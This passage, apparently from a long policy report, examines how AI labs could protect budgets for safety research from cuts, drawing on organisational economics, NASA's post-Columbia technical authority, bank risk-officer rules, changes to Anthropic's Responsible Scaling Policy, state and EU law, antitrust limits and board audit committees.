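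Neither company names the people who approved these decisions. Anthropic credits its security team with directing the April effort but does not say who authorised the team to override research, or whether research managers could object. OpenAI mostly writes "we" in its August and September posts. Employees told the New York Times that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, but that does not establish who paused training. OpenAI's September guidelines are clearer about who can stop a future run, but according to 卜 they do not specify who gets that run's chips.

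## Who should have to agree before safety resources are cut?

The invented lab's budget committee cannot lower the 4 per cent floor for safety research by its own vote, so someone else must have the power to approve a cut. The best candidates are the head of safety and an executive who runs none of the competing units, with a quick appeal to the chief executive. The experience of NASA and large banks with related arrangements suggests that requiring a signature gives little protection if the signer lacks information, depends for money on the people seeking approval, or can easily lose their job for refusing.

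### Kinds of decision right

If the head of product wants to move 1 of safety research's 4 units of compute to serving customers for three months, "agreement" from the head of safety could mean several things.

| Right | What the head of safety can do | What the others can still do |
|---|---|---|
| To be consulted | Give an opinion before the vote | Ignore it |
| To propose | Make the committee consider another source for the unit | Vote the proposal down |
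| To appeal | Take the committee's decision to a higher executive | Make the cut if that executive agrees |
| To block | Stop the cut by refusing to sign | Keep the old division, or appeal in turn |
| To decide | Set safety's allotment alone | Change the rules or replace the head of safety |

An appeal against a cut is much more useful if the cut has to wait for the result, because otherwise the safety team may lose its experiment before anyone hears the case. The value of a right to block a cut depends on what happens when nobody agrees. If last quarter's allotment continues, the head of safety can protect it by refusing to agree, but if the whole budget lapses, the safety team loses its chips too.

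Under this classification, Jan Leike's requests for compute at OpenAI counted only as proposals, and his only known appeal went to an executive who was involved in refusing them.

### Formal and real authority

Even a right to decide can be empty. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The subordinate succeeds with probability *e* and recommends his favourite. The superior succeeds with probability *E*. If she is informed, she chooses her own favourite. If she is not, she approves his, because choosing blindly could be worse. The subordinate therefore controls the decision with probability

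(1 − *E*) × *e*

In a lab, the subordinate might be the head of infrastructure, who proposes which jobs to run when chips are scarce, and the superior might be the budget committee. Suppose the head knows the facts 90 per cent of the time and the committee learns them independently 20 per cent of the time. The head's choice then prevails in 72 per cent of cases, those where only the head knows the facts. The committee decides in only 20 per cent, although it has all the formal authority. In the other 8 per cent, neither knows enough to act.

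The model also explains why the committee may not look harder. Let *B* be the superior's gain from her own favourite project, and α the fraction of that gain she expects from the subordinate's favourite. If *g*(*E*) is the cost of informing herself, she keeps checking until

*B* × (1 − α*e*) = *g*′(*E*)

A superior gains little by checking a well-informed subordinate whose interests she thinks match her own. A committee that trusts its head of infrastructure will therefore be slow to notice if he starts favouring the next training run. Too much checking also does harm, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects.

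Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that give subordinates real authority, including overloaded superiors, urgent decisions, and a requirement that several superiors agree before they intervene. The last condition means that a two-signature rule can make cuts harder to reverse. The rule protects safety resources if two people must sign before a cut, but not if infrastructure can make the cut and two people must then agree to reverse it.

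The model is simple, since people in it learn either everything or nothing, but it fits the case of OpenAI's Superalignment team. The team reportedly could not work out how much compute it was owed, so it could not show that refusing its requests broke the company's promise. The head of safety should therefore be able to check the compute scheduler's log and the list of open posts directly, without asking the people who might want to cut safety resources.

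The superior also needs information from the subordinate. In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from hers may withhold it for fear of how she will use it. A safety team that expects to lose its idle chips has the same reason to hide the fact that they are idle.

### What makes a decision shared?

If the New Yorker's account is right, Mira Murati did not feel bound by OpenAI's promise to Leike's team, although her company had announced it. Philosophers who study group action have tried to explain what makes a decision the group's rather than its leader's.

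Margaret Gilbert's answer is joint commitment, which no party can rescind alone. People create one when each openly expresses readiness to commit, together with the others, to doing something as a body. Her best-known example is two people out for a walk together. If one strides off ahead, the other has standing to object, which a stranger who happened to be walking alongside would not have. Someone who has made only a personal decision can simply change their mind.

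On Gilbert's account, each member of a budget committee can demand that the others keep to a floor of 4 units for safety if they have all told one another that they accept it and will plan around it. If the chair just announces the floor and nobody speaks, the members may only have heard the chair's decision.

However, Gilbert also allows that a group can jointly commit to accepting whatever one person decides, and most companies work roughly like this. In such a company, the chief executive could lower the floor without breaking any commitment to the committee. To prevent this, the committee members and the chief executive would have to agree that the floor can change only by a stated procedure.

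Michael Bratman's account requires less. He holds that people share an intention when each intends that they do something together, through one another's intentions and plans that fit together, and all of them know this. If two people mean to paint a house together but one insists on red and the other on blue, their plans don't fit together. But they can have different reasons for painting it. Likewise, a head of research might accept a safety floor because it helps recruitment, while the head of safety accepts it because of the danger.

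Bratman's account suggests that the committee can test an agreement by comparing its members' plans before it votes. A lab has not really settled on 4 units for safety if the training schedule needs every new chip in March, or if the recruitment team has opened no posts for people to use the 4 units.

The two philosophers disagree about what someone owes the group after changing their mind. Gilbert thinks the joint commitment itself creates an obligation. Bratman thinks the obligation usually comes from ordinary morality, for example because others have relied on an assurance. On his view, a head of research who backs out after the safety team has hired 20 people wrongs the team more than one who backs out the morning after agreeing. People with standing to object to a cut still need a written lab rule that gives them the power to stop it.

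### NASA's independent technical authority

After the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office reporting directly to the agency's head. NASA did so that July. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that safety work across the agency had continued to depend on other programmes and centres for money. In 1990, government auditors objected that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were meant to oversee, but NASA did not centralise the funding.

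By the time Columbia broke up in February 2003, a programme's budget affected how much safety work it could "buy" from a centre, and the shuttle programme's manager had a safety staff of one. An official at the Johnson Space Center held safety roles for the centre, the programme and headquarters at once, so he had to assess his own work. The safety staff lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis, so in meetings they could either approve the programme engineers' conclusions or argue against people who almost always had more information. Their position was very close to that of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior.

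The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. Only this authority could waive technical standards, and it would independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct control of the shuttle programme's safety staff.

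The Columbia Accident Investigation Board based this partly on organisations with better records. The US Navy separates technical and funding authority for submarine safety from programme management, and its nuclear ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Air Force launches, which the Aerospace Corporation checks independently, had a failure rate of 2.9 per cent, against 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. These comparisons are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of independent funding, because the Navy also trains its people unusually thoroughly, and military and commercial launches differ in other ways too.

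NASA at first did much of what the board asked. *Management Makeover* (Government Executive, 2005) reported that by April 2005 NASA officials said they had designated an independently funded authority. NASA gave "technical warrants" to individual engineers. These engineers did not report to programme managers, and headquarters paid for their warrant work from a common pool. On human safety, they had as much authority as a programme manager.

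Within about a year, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, began to move this authority into the centres' existing engineering departments. He kept engineering and safety in a separate chain of command from the programmes, and the two chains met only at the top of the agency. In *The Role of Governance*, an essay from about 2007, Griffin defends the separation by arguing that one side's priorities would otherwise always dominate.

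His example is the shuttle mission STS-121. Programme managers decided to launch, and people in the other chain appealed because they worried that foam would come off the fuel tank, the kind of fault that had destroyed Columbia. The two sides could not agree at lower levels, so the appeal reached Griffin. He let the launch go ahead in July 2006, and the crew returned safely. Griffin thought the process had worked, because a decision of that size deserved top management's attention.

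Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia board, had wanted a process that could settle such disputes without top managers. At a congressional hearing on the board's report, he said that NASA should not rely on those managers to intervene once "cost and schedule pressures have resumed", according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. His worry applies strongly to AI labs, where the chief executive who hears the appeal may also have promised investors the launch.

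The shuttle flew 22 more times after the loss of Columbia without losing a crew. But it had lost 2 of its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 67 per cent chance of 22 safe flights in a row even if nothing had improved. The record is therefore weak evidence for either man's design.

In its 2025 annual report, NASA's safety advisory panel named adequate resources and independence from cost and schedule pressure among the principles behind the agency's technical authority. The panel was concerned that staff departures, leadership changes and uncertain budgets could weaken oversight, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026).

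### Bank risk officers and compliance staff

Bank regulators have paid more attention to protecting the person who has to say no. The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and supervisors, recommended in its 2015 governance principles that large banks have a chief risk officer with enough stature, independence and resources to challenge the business, and no responsibility for earning revenue. The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. A bank that removes its risk officer should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

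The Basel principles are guidance that national authorities apply in their own ways. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's 2014 rule for large bank holding companies required a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. It also required the officer's pay to be consistent with giving an objective assessment of risk.

Some evidence suggests that this helps. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at American bank holding companies. Companies that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint strong risk officers, so some of the difference could come from their caution rather than from the officers' powers.

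A formal power to refuse cuts is of little use while nobody holds the post that carries it. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022 and collapsed in March 2023, though the vacancy doesn't by itself explain the collapse. A lab should name a deputy who can refuse a cut when there is no head of safety. Otherwise, cuts will be easiest to make just after a head of safety resigns.

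US Justice Department prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges and what penalty to seek. In the September 2024 edition of *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, the department tells them to ask whether the company has refused requests for compliance resources, and on what grounds, and whether it spends disproportionately more on technology for finding market opportunities than on technology for detecting risks.

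A lab could easily keep the records needed to answer the same questions about safety. The committee's minutes would list each refused request, the reason, and where the chips or staff positions went instead. But prosecutors ask these questions only once they are investigating possible misconduct, and companies can prepare good answers in advance. There is little evidence on whether the questions have led companies to spend more on compliance.

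### What the labs' safety officers may decide

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from several parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. It can recommend approving a release, running more tests or adding stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject this advice, so the group cannot block a release or make the final decision. A board committee oversees leadership's decisions.

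This right also does not extend to dividing compute or staff positions. The April 2025 edition of the framework makes leadership responsible for resourcing the work. The group can advise that a model needs better monitoring, but someone else has to provide the chips. OpenAI also did not name the group's members in that edition, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out, so outsiders could not tell how many ran units that compete with safety. In May 2026 the company published a separate framework on its legal duties but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, according to OpenAI (2026).

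OpenAI's September guidelines for training go further, since senior research and safety leaders could each veto a run. But the veto doesn't cover the safety budget. If management cut the testing team by half, the safety leader could still veto a run, but would have to choose between blocking runs for lack of evidence and approving them with less evidence.

Anthropic has given one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer, more explicit authority. In earlier editions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company committed to maintaining the post. Under the version adopted in October 2024, the officer approved relevant training and release decisions and oversaw the policy's implementation, including whether it had enough resources. That last duty is the closest either company has come to giving a safety officer a say over the budget. But the duty did not clearly let the officer block a cut,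 and it covered only what the policy required, which leaves out much open-ended safety research.

The Responsible Scaling Officer may also have a conflict of interest. When Anthropic adopted that version of the policy, it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, who was also its chief science officer. Someone in that job understands the models very well but has a stake in the research that competes with safety for chips.

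Anthropic committed to appointing the officer from the first version of its policy through version 2.2, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The main parts of version 3.4, in force since 8 July, include a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The officer's 2024 duties show what a lab was willing to put in writing, but they may not match the officer's powers today.

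Other companies had written down even less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers found it unclear who had the final say or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, while Anthropic scored 75 per cent. The scores measure published commitments, so a company with good unpublished rules would still score badly.

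### Testing a two-signature rule

Suppose the invented lab requires both the head of safety and the chief operating officer, who chairs the committee, to sign off on any cut that takes safety research below its floor. Moving the team to older chips or freezing its vacant posts counts as a cut. If either refuses, the existing allotment continues. Either can appeal to the chief executive, who has five working days to decide and must send written reasons to a board committee.

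Requiring a second signature prevents some harmful cuts but also delays some sensible ones. Suppose each signatory would approve 30 per cent of harmful cuts and refuse 10 per cent of sensible ones. If they judge independently, requiring both signatures would let through 9 per cent of harmful cuts and hold up 19 per cent of sensible ones. If both just do what the chief executive wants, the second signature changes nothing.

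The head of safety could refuse every cut, however wasteful the team's use of its chips, but the rule limits the deadlock by having the chief executive decide after about a week. If the head of safety wrongly refuses to give up 1 unit, the rest of the lab loses about 1 unit-week out of the lab's weekly 100. Safety could easily lose more than that from an interrupted experiment.

A serious outage cannot wait a week, so the head of infrastructure could borrow 1 unit from safety for up to 48 hours without a signature. Infrastructure would have to repay it within two weeks and could not borrow again until it had. The head of safety might also try to trade a signature for something else, such as a product delay. Limiting the veto to cuts in safety's own resources reduces this danger, because the rest of the budget can go ahead without that signature.

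Requiring two signatures can also make both signers careless, since each can assume that the other has checked, and each can blame the other after a disaster. NASA's arrangement under Griffin offers a partial remedy, because the people who signed before a flight certified different things. Engineers certified that the technical requirements would support safe operation, the programme manager certified that the programme had met them, and the safety office certified that the manager had complied.

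The lab could divide responsibility in a similar way. The chief operating officer would state why the lab needs the chips and which other sources the committee considered. The head of safety would state which tests or experiments would stop and what the lab would no longer know as a result. If a skipped test later turned out to matter, the record would show who judged the lab could do without it.

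Capture is harder to deal with, because a head of safety whose pay, promotion and shares depend on the executives who want the chips may sign whatever they ask for. The problem is worse if safety reports to research, as it has at OpenAI since July 2026, because the executive who wants the cut may be the head of safety's boss. The Basel approach would help by requiring someone outside management to approve the head of safety's appointment, pay and dismissal, and by requiring the lab to disclose a removal publicly.

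A head of safety whose job is secure may still refuse a cut by mistake or just to protect the team's size. The chief operating officer can then appeal, using the usage reports and the outside checks on the team's findings as evidence. The chief executive can overrule the refusal, but only under their own name and with reasons that the board committee will read.

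## What makes a budget commitment hold under pressure?

The chief executive of the invented lab can overrule a head of safety who refuses a cut, so the safety floor holds only as long as the chief executive wants to keep it. The chief executive may sincerely want to keep it in January but no longer want to by October, when a rival has released a better model and customers are leaving. Some mechanisms make it harder to cut the floor at that point, but they differ a good deal in who can undo them.

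### Why a lab breaks its own plan

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the people who made it will later want to abandon it, even when events turn out as they expected. In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that vows not to build flood defences for anyone who settles on a flood plain, but builds them once people live there.

Suppose the invented lab's managers ask in January what they should do if a strong rival model comes out in October. They could take safety research's 4 units of compute for the quarter and use them to serve customers. On a scale that covers both money and safety, they estimate a gain of 10 points within that quarter and a loss of 15 points over the following years from the missed research. In January, both the gain and the loss are still in the future, so the managers prefer to keep the floor.

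In October the rival releases its model. The managers now give full weight to the current quarter and half weight to anything later, perhaps because they are about to raise money. The gain still counts as 10, but the loss now counts as 7.5. They therefore cut the floor, though they have learned nothing since January that would justify the change.

A penalty for breaking the promise can reverse the decision. It has to exceed 2.5 points if it comes in the same quarter. If it comes a year later, the managers give it half weight too, so it has to exceed 5. If there is also only an even chance that anyone notices the cut, it has to exceed 10. The table shows the choice for different gains when the penalty is certain and immediate.

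| Gain from cutting the floor | Choice in January | October, no cost | October, cost of 7.5 | October, cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 10 | Keep | Cut | Keep | Keep |
| 20 | Cut | Cut | Cut | Keep |
| 30 | Cut | Cut | Cut | Cut |

A penalty of 7.5 points reproduces the January choices exactly. A penalty of 20 also protects the floor when the gain is 20, but the managers would have wanted an exception in that case even in January, so a stronger commitment is not always better.

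A lab can also break its word without any change in how it weighs the future. Suppose that keeping the floor in October would leave it 3 points worse off, but that the January promise attracts researchers worth 6 points who would stay away if they expected a cut. Making and keeping the promise gains the lab 3 points overall. But by October the researchers have moved house and started work, and the lab gains another 3 points by breaking the promise. OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team, which Leike called a retention tool, was open to this problem.

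### Who can undo each kind of promise?

| Device | Who can undo it | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal rule | Whoever made it, usually top management | An unpleasant meeting |
| Ring-fenced chips | Whoever controls the accounts and the scheduler | Interrupted experiments and a transfer that staff can see |
| Supermajority in the budget committee | Enough members, or whoever can change the voting rule | Time spent winning the extra votes |
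| Term in the company's charter | Directors and shareholders together | A shareholder vote and a public filing |
| Contract with an outsider | Both parties, or the lab alone if it pays | The outsider's price, or damages |
| Public reporting | The lab, by no longer publishing | Questions from staff, investors and the press |
| Law | The legislature | A public political fight |

Ring-fencing means giving the safety team control of particular chips, so anyone who wants to cut the team's compute has to take chips away, which is harder to do quietly than refusing a request. But a fixed set of chips ages and, as with OpenAI's promise, becomes a smaller share of the lab's compute as the lab grows, so the lab also has to promise to add chips.

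How well a supermajority rule protects a budget depends on who votes. The invented lab's committee has eight members, so a rule requiring six votes would let any three block a cut. But if seven of the eight owe their jobs to a chief executive who wants the cut, the chief executive can easily get six votes. The rule also gives no protection if five members can vote to replace it with a simple majority, so changing the rule must also require six votes.

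A charter is harder to change. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the directors must propose a charter amendment and the shareholders must approve it. A founder who controls both the board and the shareholder vote can still change the charter quickly. Charters also suit broad terms better than numbers, since a court would struggle to decide whether a lab had met a 4 per cent floor in a quarter when chips arrived late. A court could more easily apply a term that requires someone outside management to consent before any cut.

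A contract with an outside party is harder to break because that party can sue. For example, if a lab contracted to give a university group 1,000 H100-equivalents for three years and did not deliver, the university could claim damages. A safety team inside the lab cannot sue, because it is part of the company that would be breaking the contract. A lab can therefore bind itself more firmly to outside researchers than to its own, although outsiders may not get access to its best models.

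Public reporting makes people more likely to notice when a lab breaks its other promises, though it can't prevent a breach by itself. Timing matters because a lab that reports once a year may not reveal a February cut to safety resources until the following January, after the managers who made it have already benefited.

### The case for flexibility

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, argues that binding promises about AI are hard to get right. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his personal account of the rewrite, he writes that they can tie a company to measures that turn out not to help safety. He adds that staff who find a requirement unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and that the work of complying tends to fall on the most safety-minded people, who then have less time for what they consider more urgent.

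Karnofsky's main example is Anthropic's promise to meet a certain standard of security. In practice, much of the effort went into a few measures, above all limits on how much data could leave the company's systems. He thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats.

This is a good argument against promising particular measures years ahead. It applies less to a guaranteed minimum of compute or staff, because the safety team can still change what it does with them.

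Gan's model supports that distinction, within limits. In the model, fixing a constant share before knowing how safety research works adds little to the probability of catastrophe unless safety work also advances capability. Without such spillover, the regulator already knows how much delay and lost service each share will cause, and learning that safety research is more or less productive hardly changes which of the acceptable shares is safest. In these cases, not knowing how safety research works added at most 1.13 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, even when Gan varied the model's other assumptions.

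If safety work also speeds up capability research, an effect called spillover, a given safety share causes less delay, and a regulator who knew this would set a higher share. In one of Gan's main cases, learning whether spillover exists would cut the largest loss from 5.9 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is unusually weak would not reduce it.

A floor suits this kind of error better than a fixed share, because a lab that discovers spillover can still go above it. Gan's result also weakens the common argument that a lab should wait to see how well safety research works before it commits. But the regulator in the model always keeps its promise, so the result covers only what is lost by committing early. The recommended shares, though robust, also leave the probability of catastrophe above 99 per cent if danger continues after the period that Gan models and customers can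 use all the freed compute.

A notice period gives a lab some flexibility without leaving the decision to people under pressure. Suppose the invented lab's managers may cut the floor, but the cut takes effect only in the next quarter. In October, the gain of 10 points is then also in the future, so it counts as 5 against a loss of 7.5, and the managers keep the floor. If the gain is 20, it counts as 10 and they make the cut, as they would have chosen in January. No fine is needed, but the delay must be longer than the five working days the chief executive has to decide an appeal.

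The drawback is that a lab may need to respond to a real emergency in less than three months. Notice also does nothing about the researchers who joined because of the promise, since the lab has already benefited from hiring them.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known published commitment of this kind, and Anthropic later changed it. In the first version, from September 2023, the company said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not meet its own safety procedures for them (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The procedures were grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels, with higher levels required for more capable models.

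Anthropic had loosened some terms before 2026. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company dropped a provision for using 1 per cent of compute to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. Anthropic replaced this provision, probably the closest thing in the policy to a compute floor, with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers. It also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its third-level security standard had to stop, and it put that level into effect the same month.

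The second version also gave Anthropic more room to relax its restrictions. GovAI reports that the first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second, Anthropic might do so if another developer was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contained the general pledge to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' level of protection if every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safety measures. Anthropic turned its most demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry and moved its own goals to a public roadmap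 that it describes as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic's main reason is that overall danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026), announcing the new version, gives three further reasons. First, its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, particularly for biological weapons, so the results were a weak argument for others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to meet alone. The research organisation RAND had described the top standard for protecting models from theft as "currently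 not possible".

GovAI points out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. A budget trigger has the same weakness if the people who interpret a test also lose computing power when the model fails it.

Critics reply that people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, whom Zvi quotes, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Others say that people made career decisions because of it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argues that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another points to the money Anthropic's leaders stand to make from its share listing. Karnofsky answers that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised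 what to whom, and that he always expected the policy to change radically.

Some of the critics accept the decision itself. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held to account for making the promise. Zvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change instead of quietly breaking the policy later. He still expects the change to make future promises less credible, both Anthropic's own and those between labs.

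The timing somewhat supports Anthropic's account. The company changed the policy before a pause was due, when its managers were not yet choosing between stopping a finished model and releasing it. But Karnofsky writes that the leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and that meeting the associated security requirements in that time would have meant pausing or something close to it. An outsider cannot tell whether the managers had corrected a mistake or had begun to feel the pressure that the promise was supposed to withstand.

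Either way, the change was easy to make because no outsider had to agree. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints directors. By 8 July, Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*. The February revision mainly damaged Anthropic's reputation, and the prospect of that damage was not enough to prevent it.

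The old policy affected how Anthropic used its resources while it lasted. Karnofsky credits it with pushing researchers to develop classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and with getting busy people in many departments to install and maintain them. He is unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort, but thinks the company would not have reached the same level of protection without the policy. So a promise may still move staff and chips for two or three years even if the company that made it can revoke it.

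Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" for the policy, but it doesn't specify an amount. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its roadmap at relatively low cost. The company's main objection to the old policy wouldn't have applied to such a promise, because a lab can maintain a modest minimum of safety staff whether or not its rivals do.

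### What the law requires

The most direct legal text on safety resources is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Measure 8.2 of its Safety and Security chapter concerns the management of systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the people responsible for managing these risks must have human, financial and computational resources, and access to information and knowledge. The company's management body must oversee the allocation and ensure that it is appropriate to the risks.

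The measure sets no percentage. A lab that gave safety 2 per cent of its compute and one that gave it 20 per cent could both call their allocations appropriate, and no one could dispute either claim without examining the risks. But a company that has signed the Code cannot reasonably claim that compute is a purely internal matter.

The Code is not legally binding. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. They may also show compliance in other ways. The European Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models or recall them were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines under the Act can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever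 is higher.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and would improve safety if enough companies adopted it. Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out in 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance that puts it into practice and how the company uses outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

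New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Neither state's law sets a minimum share of compute, money or staff for safety. Gan notes that the White House accord of September 2026 doesn't set aside any compute for safety either.

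SB 53 could still make a voluntary floor firmer. If a lab wrote a 4 per cent floor into its framework, the law would penalise it for missing the floor or falsely claiming to have met it. The lab could lower the floor, but it would have to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

A lab can avoid even this by putting the budget floor in a different document. Anthropic, for example, meets its statutory duties through a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. How firm a promise is therefore depends partly on which document contains it.

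The penalties are also small compared with the sums at stake. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on compute in the first half of 2026, so a $1 million penalty would equal roughly half an hour of that spending. Dean and Larsen recommend using the SB 53 framework for their proposed compute disclosures only at first. They want labs to move the disclosures as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures, where investors could sue over a false figure.

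### Why rival labs cannot simply agree on shares

A lab has less reason to cut its floor if its rivals keep theirs, because much of the pressure to cut comes from rivals' releases. But an agreement between labs to keep their floors might be illegal in the United States under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without looking at their effects, including those whose only purpose is to limit output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harm.

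If three labs agreed to give safety research at least 10 per cent of their compute, each would have to take the extra chips from customers or from capability research. A court might treat this as an agreement to sell less or to improve products more slowly. A joint cap on capability research would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because all it would do is limit the development of better products.

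Holland & Knight contrasts a promise among companies to slow down together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the second much more favorably. A commitment to spend a minimum share of resources on safety falls between the two, and a court's view of it could depend on whether the labs presented and used it to do more research or to hold back products.

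An agreement between competitors may be illegal even if its motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' defence of its ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court held that the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust suits. Courts must judge qualifying ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government face lower damages. A shared safety laboratory would fit this law more easily than a promise about how each company divides its own chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted in his September essay on pacing AI that some useful forms of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers.

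Each lab can set and publish its own minimum for safety work, or admit outside evaluators, without anyone else's consent. Publicly offering to raise that minimum if rivals do the same is legally riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated some invitations to collude as violations even when nobody accepted.

Labs may also lobby together for a legal minimum, since antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to government. They would have to be careful about any other joint action they took while lobbying. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington defence lawyers who had jointly refused new cases until the city passed legislation raising their fees. The refusal was illegal even though the lawyers were free to lobby together for the legislation.

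## How far can a board of directors do this job?

When the chief executive of the invented lab overrules the head of safety, the reasons go to a committee of the board. This restrains the chief executive only if the directors can find out what happened and act on it. Boards have long done similar work on company accounts, for which American law gives them specific powers. Delaware courts also expect directors to monitor their company's most important risks.

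### What an audit committee can demand

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 301, every member of the audit committee at a company listed on an American stock exchange must be an independent director, who takes no consulting or advisory fees from the company and has no other affiliation with it. The committee hires, pays and supervises the outside auditor, and settles the auditor's disagreements with management. It must also give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about the accounts.

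The committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay them and the auditor whatever the committee thinks appropriate, so an executive who dislikes the auditor's questions cannot cut the auditor's fee in response. NASA's safety offices had no such protection before the Columbia accident, because they depended on funding from the programmes they were checking.

However, the guarantee covers only the people who check the accounts, not any operating department. If a lab copied section 301 for safety, its board committee could spend what it liked on outside evaluators and technical advisers, but management would still decide what resources safety research gets.

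Some evidence suggests that these committees work. April Klein found in 2002 that large American companies whose audit committees were more independent showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Lawrence Abbott, Susan Parker and Gary Peters reported in 2004 that companies were less likely to have to correct their published accounts if their audit committees were fully independent and met at least four times a year. These correlations could overstate the effect, because honest managers may be more willing to appoint independent directors. Even Enron's audit committee appeared excellent. Its chairman, Robert Jaedicke, was an accounting professor and a former dean of Stanford's business school.

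### The duty to watch central risks

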